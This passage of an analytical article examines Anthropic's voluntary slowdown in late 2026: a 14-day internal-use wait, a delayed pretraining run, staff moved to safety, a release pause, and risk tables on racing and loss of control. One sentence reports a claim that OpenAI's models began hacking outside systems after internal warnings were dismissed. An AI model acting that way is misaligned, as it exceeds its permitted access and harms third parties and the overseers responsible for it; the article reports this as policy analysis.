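The most important improvement on his June proposal is the power to block a model's internal use as well as its release. That would lower T, the payoff for racing alone, even for a company that did not plan to sell its new model.

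Amodei does not think voluntary measures are enough. Even if most companies behaved safely, he wrote, "the defection of one company" would endanger the public. Suppose, for illustration, that four of the five companies at the frontier each have a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and a careless fifth has a 10% chance. If these chances are independent, the total risk is about 17%.

| Change | Total risk |
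|---|---|
| None | 17.0% |
| One careful company stops altogether | 15.3% |
| A law makes the careless company as safe as the others | 9.6% |

In this example, a law holding the careless company to the ordinary standard lowers the total risk more than four times as much as closing a careful one. So a careful company that wants to lower that risk may do better to fight for the law than to close. The comparison leaves out any effect on the other companies' pace, which a closure might slow or leave unchanged.

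Congress had not passed such a law by early December. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and a spokesperson for Senator Schumer said the party would make AI a top priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the administration would veto anything they passed, so a bill would need the two-thirds vote in each house required to override a veto. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful because she thought Republicans had seen the consequences of their inaction.

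In September, Amodei's forecast was for six to twelve months later, which is March to September 2027. If he was right, the new Congress would have between two and nine months to pass a law and see it take effect. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei also wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. That would let states act in the meantime, though a state cannot negotiate with China.

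### Fourteen days and six weeks

Anthropic has begun slowing down without a law requiring it. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will now wait 14 days before using that model in research on making future models more capable. Safety and security researchers can use it immediately. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) notes that Amodei suggested a law might require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

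Researchers can keep using the old model while they wait for the new one, so how much the wait slows a company depends on how much better the new model is at research. If the new model makes research twice as fast as the old one does, a 14-day wait sets the company back by only seven days.

| How much the new model speeds up research | Delay from a 14-day wait | From 60 days | From 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
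| 1.5 times | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 3 times | 9 days | 40 days | 60 days |

The rule usefully holds back more progress as self-improvement gets faster, but a 14-day wait can never delay a company by more than two weeks per model. If only the leader follows the rule, the wait also gives its competitors time to catch up, which is why a similar rule raised the risk of catastrophe in Gan's simulation. Anthropic's trial is therefore more useful as a test of whether a waiting period is practical than as a way to slow the industry.

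Anthropic also postponed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that the company would wait longer if necessary. He called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half the lead over a rival three months behind, and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China, which he puts six to twelve months behind.

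In the earlier example, company A would finish in month 24 with a 10% chance of losing control, and each month of delay lowered the risk by one percentage point. If A is three months ahead of B, it can wait six weeks and still finish first, and the risk falls to about 8.6%. But if A is only one month ahead, the same delay lets the less careful B finish first, and the risk rises to 14%. A short delay by one company therefore lowers the risk when its lead is longer than the delay, and can otherwise raise it. Amodei's argument for slowing only as far as the lead allows uses the same reasoning.

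The delay may also be shorter than it looks. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait, so the model they start training in January could be better than the one they would have started in November.

Moving staff could slow Anthropic for longer. It has transferred dozens of technical employees from the teams that build its models to work on alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. This changes how it divides resources between speed and safety, the central choice in most models of the race. But Anthropic can move people back, and Parekh reports that Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

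Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. According to Parekh, the pause will last until the company is better at detecting misuse. This measure works differently from the training delay, though some reports conflated the two. Delaying training slows the growth of capability, while pausing releases protects the public from misuse but still allows the company to develop stronger models in private. Rivals then take longer to find out what it has built, which makes pacing harder to sustain. Anthropic could offset this by letting METR report on its unreleased models.

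Security is the one area where Anthropic can change a rival's position without anyone's agreement. It says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems and put its most sensitive models on restricted computers. Rivals that are behind fall further behind if they can steal less. But Anthropic would want to protect its most valuable property anyway, so these measures are weaker evidence of a sacrifice than the transfer of staff.

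### What investors and OpenAI did

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when it announced the training delay, although companies often say that investors will not let them slow down. It had listed its shares eleven days earlier, on 19 November, in the largest initial public offering on record, which raised $81 billion, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

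This counts against the idea that shareholders punish any slowdown, but one morning's trading is weak evidence. Nolan describes rumours that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption, which might have raised the price by themselves. Investors may also have seen the delay as a sign that the company was confident in its lead. They would probably react differently to a year's pause that let OpenAI overtake it.

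Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay its own public offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". Staying private may spare the company some pressure to grow quickly. But Basu reports that it was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and they will expect a return too. The delay affected who would own OpenAI's shares, but the company could still develop AI just as fast.

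On the day of the White House accord, OpenAI also presented products designed to make AI more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant. During Altman's speech, the New York Times reported that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is accurate, better information inside the company was not enough to change its behaviour, which supports giving that information to somebody with different incentives.

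### A real shift, self-interest or just talk

Those who see a real shift can point out that Anthropic delayed a model, moved some of its most valuable researchers and let outsiders in while competitors were a few months behind. Each sacrifice is small and reversible, but together they disprove the strongest form of the inevitability argument, that competition leaves a company no room at all to slow down. They don't show that a company could stop for a year.

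Former allies of the company are not convinced. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September over safety concerns, spoke at a protest outside its San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading. More than 100 protesters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Some researchers argue that the company has pushed the whole industry closer to self-improving AI. Anthropic's actions that autumn do not refute this argument, because a company can slow down by six weeks after speeding up the industry by more than that.

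Others suspect that established companies want rules to protect their position. Anthropic's partnership with Accenture shows how expensive outside evaluation can be, and a newcomer would find it harder to afford. A limit on the pace of the whole industry would also tend to keep the current leader ahead. But the leader is the first to reach capability thresholds and waiting periods, and followers can use that time to catch up. Self-interest may explain why Anthropic favours rules in general, but it doesn't easily explain why the company would propose these rules, or delay its own model before any rule required it to.

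The view that it was mostly talk fits the collective steps best. The September endorsements set no schedule, and the accord set no speed limit or penalty. President Trump pressed the companies to police themselves, and by December racing had no worse consequences for any company than it had in July. Competitors did gain a little more information about Anthropic.

An early test will come in January. Anthropic has said it will postpone training again if it has not improved its security and alignment enough by then, even though its rivals may have narrowed its lead further. The test for the accord's other signatories is whether they name their outside evaluators, give them access to unreleased models and let them publish what they find.
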